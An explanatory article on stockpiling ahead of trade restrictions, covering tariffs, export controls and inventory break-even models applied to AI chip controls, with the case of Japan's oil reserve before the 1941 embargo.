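# Stockpiling ahead of trade sanctions: historical cases, economic research and lessons for AI chip controls

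## What stockpiling ahead of a restriction is and how it is measured

Buyers who expect a government to tax, restrict or ban a good often buy more of it before the rule takes effect. Suppose a company builds radio equipment around an imported chip, and no other supplier makes one that fits. In January its managers learn that the chip maker's government will probably stop sales to them in May. So they order more than twice what the factory needs, store the surplus in a warehouse, and supply the factory from it from May until the chips run out.

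Anticipatory stockpiling is buying and storing more of a good than current use requires because the buyer expects a trade restriction. Front-loading, or demand pull-forward, is a wider term for moving purchases earlier to get ahead of a restriction, whether the buyer stores the goods or uses them at once. American imports of goods rose nearly 11 per cent at the start of 2025, as new tariffs approached, but not all of the extra goods went into warehouses. A good part was equipment that firms bought as investment, according to Apricitas' *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy*, an article in an economics newsletter.

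Payback is the fall in purchases below normal after the restriction starts, while buyers use up what they bought early. Much the same thing happens if the restriction does not take effect. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019) describe Londoners who hoarded Nutella before Britain's planned exit from the European Union in March 2019. After Britain postponed the exit, newspapers reported that Londoners were eating the Nutella they had stockpiled.

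### Tariffs, export controls and import bans

How much a buyer can lose by waiting depends on the kind of restriction. A tariff is a tax on imports, so it raises the price but does not cut off supply. A buyer can still get the good after the tariff takes effect, so buying early saves at most the duty, minus the cost of storage.

An export control is a rule by the seller's government that bans sales of a good abroad or requires a licence for them. An embargo stops all or most trade with a country. Either can cut off supply entirely. A factory that lacks one part may have to close, so the buyer's possible loss has little to do with the part's price. A stock that would seem excessive ahead of a tariff can therefore make sense ahead of an export control or embargo.

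Under an import ban, the buyer's own government blocks the purchase, even though the foreign seller is still willing to sell. Goods already in the country keep their value only if the ban lets their owners use or resell them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It mainly deals with "dual-use" goods, such as advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

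The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals to whom exporters may not send controlled US goods without a licence. Terms vary by entry, but BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describe the most common policy on applications as a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception. Listing a company does not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries.

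The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology or equipment. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of one, that is itself such a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips that any firm makes for the Chinese company Huawei with US technology, software or equipment. A buyer like Huawei cannot avoid the control by moving its orders to a factory in a third country, so buying early is one of its few legal responses.

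### When the notice period starts

The notice period runs from when buyers first have reason to expect a restriction to when it takes effect. It is often much longer than the official notice. For example, the White House announced the American steel tariff on 1 March 2018, 22 days before it took effect on 23 March. But the Commerce Department had opened an investigation into steel imports in April 2017. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, count about 11 months from the opening of the investigations to the first tariffs, for both steel and Chinese goods, and find that firms began to import more about four quarters before the tariffs.

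Buyers can also learn from earlier restrictions that another may be coming. The United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in successive lists. Before the third list's tariff took effect in September 2018, importers of those products had seen the investigation open, the president decide to act on its findings, and two earlier lists take effect. Any of these events could have prompted early orders. Carreras-Valle and Lee count backwards from the day each firm first faced a higher tariff, rather than treating one of these events as the moment importers learned of it.

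Governments that worry about stockpiling try to give almost no official notice. BIS issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 in a form that let it enforce them before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit office. But in September 2022 the president's national security adviser had given a speech about using export controls to keep as large a lead as possible, which BIS later described as a preview of the rule it released on 7 October. An attentive chip buyer therefore had some weeks' warning. A leaked draft can give as much warning as a speech, or more, because it may contain the technical thresholds.

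On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule on chip design and remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, described some of the rule's provisions as "generally anticipated" and others as unexpected. Provisions of the same rule can therefore have different notice periods.

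Buyers sometimes know when a restriction is due to start but not whether it will. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. An affected affiliate knows when its access might end, but also that BIS has already postponed the date once. Buyers may also rush orders to avoid a measure that never takes effect. In October 2025 American importers faced a threatened tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese goods from 1 November. PYMNTS's *Tariffs Lead US Importers to ‘Front-Load’ Orders* describes a pushchair maker that rushed in as much of its spring orders as it could. Talks between the two governments then removed the threat.

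### A worked example

Suppose a firm normally buys and uses 100 units of an imported part each month and holds no spare stock. In January it learns of a restriction that will start in May. It buys 250 units a month from January to April but still uses only 100. By the end of April it has bought 1,000 units and used 400, so 600 remain.

The usual measure of such a stock is months of cover, which is the stock in hand divided by monthly use. Here, a stock of 600 divided by monthly use of 100 gives 6 months of cover.

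| Period | Bought per month | Used per month | Stock at end | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| January to April | 250 | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| May to October | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| From November, if the restriction is a tariff | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| From November, if it is a complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a tariff, the firm can then skip six months of orders or halve its orders for a year. Either way, it orders 600 fewer units than usual. If it skips six months, it buys and uses 1,000 units from January to October, the same as if it had expected no tariff, but it buys some of them earlier. With a ban, the stock postpones the factory's shutdown from the start of May to the start of November.

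Cover depends on how fast the firm uses the part as much as on how many it holds. If the firm's business grows and it needs 150 units a month, the same 600 units last four months. If it saves the part for its best products and uses 60 a month, they last ten months.

The table leaves out prices, and a real tariff also reduces how much people want to buy. *Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes*, by Riker (2019) of the US International Trade Commission, includes both stockpiling and this fall in demand in a small model of one industry facing a 25 per cent tariff. When storage is cheap, imports rise 12 per cent after the announcement, buyers store about 15 per cent of what comes in, and imports then fall 46 per cent from the higher level. When storage costs too much for stockpiling to pay, imports do not rise beforehand and fall by 28 per cent. Part of the difference between the two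 falls comes from the higher starting point. Measured from the level before the announcement, imports fall about 39 per cent with stockpiling, and the remaining 11-point difference is payback.

### How researchers detect it

Most studies start with customs data, which give monthly imports by product and country. The data cover every importer and every means of transport, and a surge shows up quickly. They do not show what happens to the goods after they cross the border.

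Company accounts fill some of that gap because they include inventories. Carreras-Valle and Lee matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 listed American companies from 2012 to 2019 and showed that imports and inventories rose together before the tariffs. But the shipping records include only sea freight, which carries about half of US imports by value, and the accounts give only one inventory figure per firm each quarter, with no breakdown by product. Firms also place large, infrequent orders. The median company in the sample imported in only 20 of 32 quarters, so a single big order is weak evidence of stockpiling, and researchers have to average across many companies.

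Sellers' inventories matter as well. *Racing Against Tariffs* (de Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) examines countries whose exports to the United States jumped in early 2025. Where net exports added an extra percentage point to growth, inventories typically subtracted 0.4 points, so exporters seem to have met part of the rush from stock. That part moved existing goods from one country's inventories to another's.

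Months of cover makes inventories comparable across firms, but it needs a baseline. American car dealers held 89 days of stock in March 2025, according to the research firm Cox Automotive, cited in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Companies' Inventory Stockpiling Nears End*. Dealers always keep some cars in stock, so only the excess over their normal cover could be a response to tariffs.

The most persuasive method compares threatened goods with goods under no threat. In May 2024 the White House announced that tariffs on Chinese electric-vehicle batteries and on Chinese steel and aluminium would rise from 7.5 to 25 per cent, and the increase took effect in late September. *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?* (Cook, Dzholos and Matschke, 2025) compares the growth of these imports with a trend based on other suppliers. In July, battery imports from China were more than 15 percentage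 points above that trend, while steel and aluminium imports from China fell below it. Both groups of goods faced the same tariff and had the same notice. The paper attributes the difference to the alternatives available, since more than half of America's imported batteries came from China, while buyers of metal could turn to Canada or to domestic mills.

Comparing threatened goods with unthreatened ones works less well if the threat also changes purchases of the unthreatened goods. Carreras-Valle and Lee found that before a tariff on one country's product, firms also bought more of the same product from countries that the tariff would not affect. In that case the benchmark rises too, so the measured surge is too small.

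Throughout the 1990s, Congress considered each summer whether Chinese goods should keep their low tariffs, so Alessandria and his co-authors could study the effect of the same threat repeatedly. Imports of goods at risk of higher tariffs rose before the decision and fell after it, especially for goods that keep well in storage. The researchers compared this trade with American imports from other countries and with European imports to remove ordinary seasonal swings, such as orders for Christmas.

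### Why a rise in purchases is not enough

Even without a threatened restriction, a firm may buy more of a part because its own sales have risen or the part's price has dropped. In a shortage, buyers place extra orders, sometimes the same order with several suppliers, because they fear getting nothing. All of these can coincide with a threatened restriction, and in the chip trade they often do.

Imports in the months after a surge help show whether buyers were front-loading or demand was growing. In March 2025, American imports of chemicals from the euro area and of information technology products from Taiwan both rose far above trend. De Soyres and colleagues found that the chemical imports fell sharply in April, reversing most of the spike, as would be expected from front-loading. The imports from Taiwan kept rising, which suggests growing demand, though two months is a short time and buyers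 who still feared a tariff would have had reason to keep stockpiling.

This test fails for a complete export ban, because legal purchases drop to zero whether or not the buyer stockpiled. An analyst would instead have to know the buyer's inventories or track how long it keeps making products that need the banned part.

Researchers who treat purchases as use also misjudge how strongly trade responds to a tariff. If a 25 per cent tariff eventually reduces the purchases of the firm in the table from 100 to 80 units a month, the true fall is 20 per cent. The trade elasticity, meaning the percentage change in imports for a one per cent change in their cost, is then −0.8. An analyst who starts the comparison in April, when the firm bought 250 units, finds a fall of 68 per cent and an elasticity of −2.7. Using a much fuller model, Carreras-Valle and Lee find that anticipation roughly doubles the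 measured elasticity. Starting the comparison before the investigation opened corrects the long-run figure but not the short-run one, because imports still dip while firms use up their stockpiles.

Tariff cuts that buyers anticipate lead to the same overstatement. The North American Free Trade Agreement cut tariffs in stages known in advance, and Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, found that firms delayed purchases before each cut and drew down their inventories. Imports fell before the cut even though use of the goods had not, so comparing imports before and after the cut overstates the response to the lower tariff.

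With an export ban, the confusion affects when the damage appears to occur. In the worked example, imports stop in May but production continues until November, so anyone who judged the ban by the factory's output in July would conclude that it had failed.

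## When buying early pays: the inventory model

In the worked example, the firm built up six months of stock before the restriction began. That would be worthwhile for some parts and a waste of money for others, depending on how much the firm stands to lose by waiting and how much it costs to store the part.

### The break-even rule

A firm that will need one unit k months after the deadline can either buy it just before the deadline and store it, or buy it when it is needed.

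Storing the unit costs h × k. Here h is the holding cost, meaning what it costs per month to keep a unit in stock, as a share of its price. It covers interest, storage and loss of value. If the firm waits, it may have to pay a tariff of size t. When p is the probability that the tariff takes effect, the firm should expect the price to rise by p × t. Buying the unit early therefore pays if

h × k < p × t

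The left side grows with each month in storage, while the right side is the same for every unit. So the firm should start with the units it will need soonest and stop where the two sides are equal:

k = (p × t) / h

The most stock worth holding at the deadline, in months of supply, is the expected tariff divided by the monthly holding cost. A 50 per cent chance of a 25 per cent tariff gives an expected tariff of 12.5 per cent, so with a holding cost of 2.5 per cent a month, the limit is 5 months' supply.

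| Months after the deadline | Holding cost (% of price) | Expected duty avoided (% of price) | Expected gain (% of price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

Suppose the firm spends $100,000 a month on the part, so five months of stock costs $500,000. If the tariff takes effect, the firm avoids $125,000 in duty and pays $37,500 in holding costs. If it does not, the firm loses the $37,500. At even odds the expected gain is $25,000, only 5 per cent of the value of the stock. Most of that gain comes from the first three months of stock, so a cautious firm can stop there and lose little.

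The holding cost of 2.5 per cent a month comes from *Inventories, Lumpy Trade, and Large Devaluations* (Alessandria, Kaboski and Midrigan, 2009), which uses a figure from the middle of a range of American estimates. These run from 19 to 43 per cent a year, or about 1.5 to 3.5 per cent a month, and include warehousing, handling, taxes, insurance, theft and obsolescence. At 1.5 per cent a month, the same tariff threat justifies holding about eight months' supply, and at 3.5 per cent about three and a half months'. The estimates leave out interest, which at 6 per cent a year would add about half a percentage point a month. The paper also cites research that puts inventory costs in developing countries at about three times the American level, which would justify holding less than two months' supply.

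### From a tariff to a ban

After a ban the firm cannot buy the good legally at any price, so t has to mean something else: the extra value of the good over the best substitute, as a share of its price. Suppose an imported chip costs $100, and after a ban the firm would pay up to $200 for one rather than switch to an inferior chip. Then t is 100 per cent. With the same even odds and the same holding cost, the firm should hold 20 months of cover. (If holding costs compound, as interest does, the figure is about 16.)

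The rule can give absurd results for a cheap part in an expensive product. If a firm makes $200 on each radio unit and cannot build one without a $10 chip, t is 2,000 per cent and the rule gives 400 months of stock, or about 33 years, which no firm would hold. In such a case the practical limits are how long the product will stay on sale, how much cash the firm has and how many chips the supplier can deliver.

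After a ban, the premium of black-market prices over legal prices gives a rough measure of t, since it shows how much extra some buyers will pay when they cannot buy legally. The measure is rough because the premium also pays the smuggler for the risk. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million and described it as surging. The B300 is an advanced graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI systems run, from the American company Nvidia.

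### Obsolescence as a holding cost

Stored electronics lose value because better products come out. If obsolescence raises the holding cost from 2.5 to 5 per cent a month, the buyer facing a possible ban should hold 10 months of supply instead of 20.

Second-hand prices suggest that 5 per cent is realistic for AI chips. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for two older Nvidia GPUs. The V100 fell from $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026, an average loss of about 5.3 per cent a month. The A100 fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900, or about 2.6 per cent a month. Neither figure includes interest or storage. Both chips lost value faster as they aged, so a new chip may lose less than the average in its first year or two, but the price data begin only three to four years after each launch.

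Processors become outdated faster than memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that computing performance on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At these rates, a processor stored for 17 months is half as fast as the best new one, while memory takes more than three years to fall that far behind. On this measure, memory is better to stockpile, provided the buyer will still have processors that work with it.

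These figures may overstate obsolescence for a buyer under a ban. A second-hand V100 is cheap partly because its owner could buy a newer Nvidia chip instead, which a buyer under a ban cannot do. For that buyer, a stored chip loses value only as fast as the available substitutes improve.

A shortage can even make stored chips gain value. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, rented for about $3.11 an hour in November 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). H100s stored for that year would have gained value. But the rent was still lower than in September 2024, so over two years they would have lost value.

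### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the firm can buy as much as it wants at today's price and will certainly use it. In practice, the firm may not have enough credit. Twenty months of cover for the firm above would cost $2 million at once, and a lender may refuse or charge a higher rate. Holding costs can also rise with the size of the stockpile, because the firm has to rent space for each further unit once its own warehouse is full.

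Suppliers may also be unable to deliver everything by the deadline. Suppose the firm uses 100 units a month and the supplier can deliver at most 250. The firm can then add only 150 units a month to its stock, so it has to start early and pay for storage before the deadline too. With the 50 per cent chance of a 25 per cent tariff, no unit is worth storing for more than five months. The best plan is to build up stock for two months and have three months of cover at the deadline, instead of five. The earlier example, in which the firm built up stock for four months and ended with six months of cover, makes sense at the same holding cost only if the 25 per cent tariff is certain.

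Prices often rise during a rush. An increase of 2.5 per cent before the deadline cuts the expected saving from 12.5 to 10 per cent, and the stock worth buying from five months' supply to four. Expected price rises can also feed a rush unrelated to trade policy. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies that rent out GPUs buying more hardware ahead of further price rises, which pushes prices higher. One-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier.

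The firm may also end up with stock it does not want, because its sales fall or it redesigns the product. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has to resell the units at half price. That adds an expected cost of 5 per cent and reduces the cover from five months to three. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of unsold Nvidia servers, so a buyer cannot count on the shortage that made old chips more valuable. A new restriction can also make earlier purchases less useful. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale after the US rule on remote access to chips in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

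Most of these omissions make the rule's answer too high. Omitting the fear of ruin can make it too low, because a firm that would go bankrupt if its factory stopped may sensibly buy more than the average outcome justifies.

### Riker's model of a whole industry

The break-even rule describes a buyer too small to affect the price. When a whole industry buys early, prices move, and Riker's model accounts for this. The model has three periods: before the government announces a tariff, between the announcement and the tariff taking effect, and afterward. Once the government announces the tariff, everyone knows it will come. Buyers choose between imports and a similar but not identical domestic product.

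Buyers store imports until there is no more profit in it. At that point

P₁ = P₂ × (1 + t) × (1 − δ) / (1 + r)

P₁ is the foreign seller's price before the tariff, and P₂ is the seller's price after it, excluding the duty. The storage cost, as a share of the good's value, is δ, and the interest rate for the period is r. If the right side is smaller than the left even when storage is zero, nobody will store the good.

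In the main simulation, imports start with half the market, the tariff is 25 per cent, and storage and interest cost 5 per cent each. Storage breaks even if the price buyers pay for imports rises by 10.5 per cent. When the price rises by 1 per cent, foreign suppliers offer 5 per cent more and domestic suppliers 2 per cent more (their supply elasticities). The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between imports and domestic products, is 4, and total demand has a price elasticity of −1. The other simulations change one or more of these numbers.

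| What changes from the main simulation | Imports after the announcement | Share of those imports stored | Imports after the tariff, compared with the period before | Buyers' price of imports after the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +12.2% | 14.9% | −46.0% | +10.5% |
| Tariff of 10% | 0 | 0 | −12.9% | +7.0% |
| Import storage cost of 20% | 0 | 0 | −28.2% | +17.0% |
| Import supply elasticity of 1 | 0 | 0 | −13.9% | +7.6% |
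| Domestic supply elasticity of 5 | +11.1% | 14.1% | −46.0% | +10.5% |
| Elasticity of substitution of 8, import storage cost of 30%, no storage cost for the domestic product | +2.1% | 0 | −36.7% | +14.1% |

The results in the other columns follow from the price rise in the last one. A 10 per cent tariff raises buyers' price by only 7 per cent, less than the 10.5 per cent needed to cover storage and interest, so no one stores anything. When storage costs 20 per cent, the price would have to rise by about 31 per cent to cover these costs, but it rises by only 17 per cent. In the main simulation, the price rises by exactly 10.5 per cent, because buyers keep adding to their stocks until there is no more profit in it.

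Foreign sellers absorb part of the tariff. In the main simulation, they raise their price by 2.3 per cent during the rush and then cut it by 11.6 per cent once the tariff applies. When their supply elasticity is only 1, they cut the price so much that buyers who wait pay only 7.6 per cent more. So a buyer using the simple rule should set t to the price rise it expects, which may be much smaller than the official tariff rate.

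In the last row, imports are too expensive to store, so buyers stockpile the domestic product instead. They expect its price to rise too, once the tariff makes more customers switch to domestic firms. Imports still go up a little because the domestic product has become more expensive.

In the main simulation, the stockpile supplies a little over a fifth of the imported goods that people use after the tariff. The simulation does not show how many months the stockpile lasts, because the model does not specify the length of a period. The model also assumes that buyers can order any amount at any time without a fixed cost.

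### Fixed costs and lumpy orders

Importers pay some costs once per shipment, whatever its size. Alessandria, Kaboski and Midrigan cite World Bank figures for a container entering Argentina: $750 for documents, $150 for customs and $600 for port handling. They estimate that such costs equal 3 to 11 per cent of a shipment's value.

A fixed cost per order makes it worth ordering less often. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on a part, each order costs another $5,000, and holding stock costs 2.5 per cent of its value a month. If the firm orders every month, it pays $5,000 in order costs and $1,250 to hold an average of half a month's stock, or $6,250 in total. Ordering every two months is cheapest, at $5,000 a month, half in order costs and half in holding costs. If it orders every four months, the total is $6,250 a month again.

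A firm that does not know exactly how much it will sell cannot order on a fixed schedule. It waits until its stock falls to a lower bound, s, and then orders enough to refill it to an upper level, S. Economists call this an (S,s) rule. The lower bound has to be above zero because deliveries take time, and the firm would otherwise often run out while waiting.

Under this rule, months with no imports alternate with large deliveries. Alessandria, Kaboski and Midrigan found this pattern in monthly data on American exports of narrowly defined goods. On average, the busiest month accounted for about half of a year's trade and the busiest three for 85 per cent, while half of the months had no trade. An American steel wholesaler in the study typically ordered from abroad about half as often as from domestic suppliers, and its foreign orders were about 50 per cent larger. Manufacturing plants in Chile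 held about 4.3 months' worth of imported materials, compared with 2.1 months' worth of domestic ones. Many importers therefore hold several months of stock before any government threatens a restriction.

A possible tariff changes both bounds. In their study of Congress's yearly votes on China, Alessandria and colleagues simulated firms that learn of a possible 10 per cent tariff 12 months in advance. One month before the decision, the lower bound is higher, so more firms order, and the gap between the bounds is wider, so each order is larger. Imports rise only in the last two or three months, because goods bought earlier must be stored for longer. They dip slightly before that rise, because some firms delay ordering so that they can place a single large order just before the decision.

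With a 50 per cent chance of the tariff, the ratio of stocks to sales peaks about 35 per cent above normal. The firms normally hold about 3.6 months of stock, so this adds roughly 1.3 months. The break-even rule, using the simulation's holding costs, gives a little under two months, which is reasonably close for such simple arithmetic.

The two approaches treat uncertainty differently. Under the break-even rule, a 50 per cent chance of a 25 per cent tariff justifies the same stock as a certain tariff of 12.5 per cent. In the ordering model, firms cannot send goods back if the tariff does not take effect, so they have a reason to wait. This incentive to wait reduced stockpiling by about 25 per cent in the version that Alessandria and colleagues fitted to the votes on China. In a similar model that Carreras-Valle and Lee use for the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, firms take three to four quarters to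 use up their extra stock.

### Goods that run out and equipment that ages

Everything so far concerns goods that the buyer uses up, such as a refinery's oil or a server maker's memory chips and processor dies (the small pieces of silicon that contain the circuits). A stock of such inputs is a reserve, and months of cover is the right measure of it. AI servers and chipmaking tools, however, are durable equipment. A server bought early can run from the day it arrives and is still running after the deadline.

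The firm in the worked example uses up its 600 parts six months into a ban. A company that runs 600 servers in a data centre still has nearly all of them by then, but it cannot add to this installed base or replace old machines with better ones. If processors keep improving at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a competitor outside the ban will be able to buy chips with twice the computing power after 17 months.

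The break-even rule needs adjusting for equipment, because a working machine earns money before the deadline. Suppose interest and loss of value cost 4 per cent of a server's price each month. If the server earns 3 per cent after electricity and other running costs, the net holding cost is 1 per cent. If it earns 4 per cent or more, buying early has no net cost, and the limit on purchases is the number of servers the company can house, power and find work for, rather than the break-even rule. Servers left in boxes for lack of electricity earn nothing, so their holding cost is the full 4 per cent.

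Equipment can remain useful long after its market price has collapsed. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and ran language models on it for a year. Nvidia had launched the chip in 2018, and its price had since fallen by more than 99 per cent. They kept 10 per cent more GPUs than they needed in case some failed, and the old chips used considerably more electricity than new ones for the same output. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chips' deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. For a buyer that cannot get newer chips, the fall in the second-hand price matters less than the electricity bill and the failure rate.

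The same component can belong to either group, depending on who owns it. A server maker soon uses up its stock of memory chips, but a data centre may use the same chips for years. Chipmaking tools are durable but need spare parts, which run out. If a chip factory buys extra machines before a ban but not spare parts, the machines may stop working long before they wear out.

Buying equipment early is still worthwhile, but whereas a ban on an input stops production on a particular date, a ban on equipment lets output continue at first. The damage appears later, as lost growth and rising costs for power and repairs.

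## Oil reserves built before embargoes: Japan to 1941 and South Africa to 1993

Oil hardly becomes obsolete, unlike chips, so the main costs of storing it are the tanks and the money tied up in it. Japan before 1941 and South Africa under apartheid both built large reserves because they expected foreign governments to cut off their oil. Japan went to war four months after its American supply stopped, while South Africa kept its economy running through twenty years of embargoes.

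### Japan's dependence on American oil

Japan's oil consumption nearly doubled between 1931 and 1937, to 100,000 barrels a day, according to Marine Corps University's *Oil & War*, a history by Robert Goralski and Russell Freeburg. Wells in Japan and Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, produced only 8,000 barrels a day, and California supplied 80 per cent of the country's oil. Okazaki and Okubo (2024), in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*, report that the United States supplied 76.7 per cent of Japan's oil imports in 1940 and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, supplied 14.6 per cent. Two governments could therefore stop about nine-tenths of Japan's oil imports.

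From 1934 the Japanese government took control of oil imports, production and refining, according to *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994), a thesis written at an American air force college. By 1941 Japan had 21 refineries, which could process nearly as much oil as the country used in a normal year. Japan could therefore buy and store crude oil and decide later which fuels to make from it.

In 1937 the government also adopted a seven-year plan for synthetic fuel. It called for 87 plants that would make about 14 million barrels a year by 1943, mostly from coal. That output would have covered less than two-fifths of 1937 consumption. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), an official study based on Japanese records and interviews with Japanese leaders, found that the plan produced no significant results.

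The reserve was more successful. Wolborsky puts it at 43 million barrels in 1941, after about ten years of accumulation. The navy owned a large part of it. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo estimated naval oil storage at no less than 3.33 million tons (about 23 million barrels, at seven barrels to the ton), according to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), a history blog's summary of his report. A companion post, *Japanese naval oil storage Tokuyama on 27 June 1941* (2024), describes one depot with room for 750,000 tons, some of it in 30 underground tanks. The attaché had reliable information that the navy kept all its tanks full. If so, the navy could add to its reserve only as fast as it could build more tanks.

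### Buying ahead of each restriction

In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its trade treaty with Japan, freeing itself to restrict exports from January 1940. Japan therefore had two years' warning before the oil embargo. During that time, Japanese purchases prompted American restrictions, which in turn prompted further purchases.

On 18 July 1940 the chairman of Standard-Vacuum, an American oil company, told the State Department that Japan had tried within 48 hours to buy 300,000 to 400,000 barrels of high-octane fuel. The next day the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, urged President Roosevelt to stop all trade with Japan. Roosevelt instead required licences for exports of aviation fuel and aircraft lubricants.

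The fuel restriction covered only grades above 87 octane. Japan bought more crude oil and lower-grade petrol, which were still unrestricted, and upgraded them in its own refineries. American exports of aviation and motor fuel to Japan reached 2.3 million barrels in the six months after the July rush, more than three times as much as in the same months a year earlier.

Another surge, this time in fuel for warships, led the United States to restrict exports of refining equipment, storage tanks and metal containers in February and March 1941. Restricting tanks was a direct way to limit stockpiling. But the United States still licensed oil exports. During 1941 Japan obtained licences for 7 million barrels of petrol and nearly 16 million barrels of crude, according to the Marine Corps University history. Together, these equalled about seven and a half months of consumption at the 1937 rate. The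 freeze in July stopped whatever Japan had not yet shipped home.

Japan also tried to replace the American supply. It bid for Mexican oil and pressed the Dutch East Indies for larger deliveries and exploration rights. The Dutch delayed, and talks broke down on 18 June 1941. By then Japan expected only about 4 million barrels from the Indies that year, enough for roughly 40 days.

Roosevelt had held back from a full embargo because he thought it might start a war. In November 1940 he wrote to his wife that, without American oil, Japan would buy more from Mexico and might be driven to seize the Dutch East Indies. Japan's oil reserve gave Western governments another reason for caution. A 1937 British study, described by Okazaki and Okubo, concluded that sanctions would take one or two years to have an effect, even with American help, because Japan had so much oil in storage.

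### A freeze that became an embargo

In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, from which it could attack the Dutch East Indies. On 25 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan then needed a licence to pay for any American goods it bought, but Roosevelt intended to allow some oil sales.

The export order that followed on 1 August also imposed only a partial ban. It prohibited sales of fuels suitable for aircraft and the raw stocks used to make them, but allowed other petroleum products up to the usual or pre-war quantities, according to *No Oil for Japan* (1941), a report in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail.

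Officials turned these partial measures into an embargo. Dean Acheson at the State Department refused to let Japan pay in dollars, and Roosevelt let the refusal stand, apparently because he feared being called an appeaser, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. As late as 28 August, Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador that Japan might still receive substantial shipments, but none came. The American government never clearly announced an oil embargo, so a Japanese official who read only the published orders would have expected more oil than Japan got.

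American officials disagreed about how Japan would respond. A State Department memorandum argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to attack the Dutch East Indies soon, because a Pacific war would leave Japan open to attack from all sides. Navy analysts correctly predicted that an embargo would probably lead to an early attack on Malaya and the Indies.

Japan's leaders had stockpiled oil for years against an embargo, yet *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* says the embargo came as a "complete surprise" to them. It is one of a series of histories that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war. Another in the series, *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, reports that the leaders had put the chance of a break in economic relations at fifty-fifty or less. Former officers had reason to present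 the United States as the side that forced the crisis, but the two statements are compatible. A fifty-fifty chance of losing nine-tenths of a country's imported oil justifies a very large reserve. The reserve may also have made the move into Indochina seem less risky. Okazaki and Okubo cite the historian Akio Watanabe's finding that hardliners in Tokyo thought Japan could manage under sanctions in the short term and would gain self-sufficiency later by taking Western colonies.

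### How many months the reserve would last

Estimates of Japan's oil stock in 1940 and 1941 range from just over 40 million to about 75 million barrels. The estimates refer to different dates, and some may count only crude oil while others include refined fuel. The table converts each estimate to the number of months the oil would have lasted. Where a source gives no rate of use, the table uses a rate from another source.

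| Estimate | Stock | Rate of use | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| British estimate, December 1940 (Warshipsresearch) | 10.8 million tons | 5 million tons a year | 26 |
| Start of 1941 (Marine Corps University) | 70 million barrels | Not stated | 16 to 24 |
| Dutch estimate, reported June 1941 (Warshipsresearch) | 6 million tons | 5 million tons a year | 14 |
| September 1941 (Marine Corps University) | 50 million barrels | 75,000 barrels a day | 22 |
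| End of 1941 (United States Strategic Bombing Survey), reduced use | 43 million barrels | 75,000 barrels a day | 19 |
| End of 1941 (United States Strategic Bombing Survey), 1937 use | 43 million barrels | 100,000 barrels a day | 14 |

The evidence for the lower figures is better, though the attaché thought the British figure was closer to the truth. The Strategic Bombing Survey had access to Japanese records. Its figure for the end of 1941 also fits the September estimate, because three months' use at the reduced rate would take 50 million barrels down to about 43 million.

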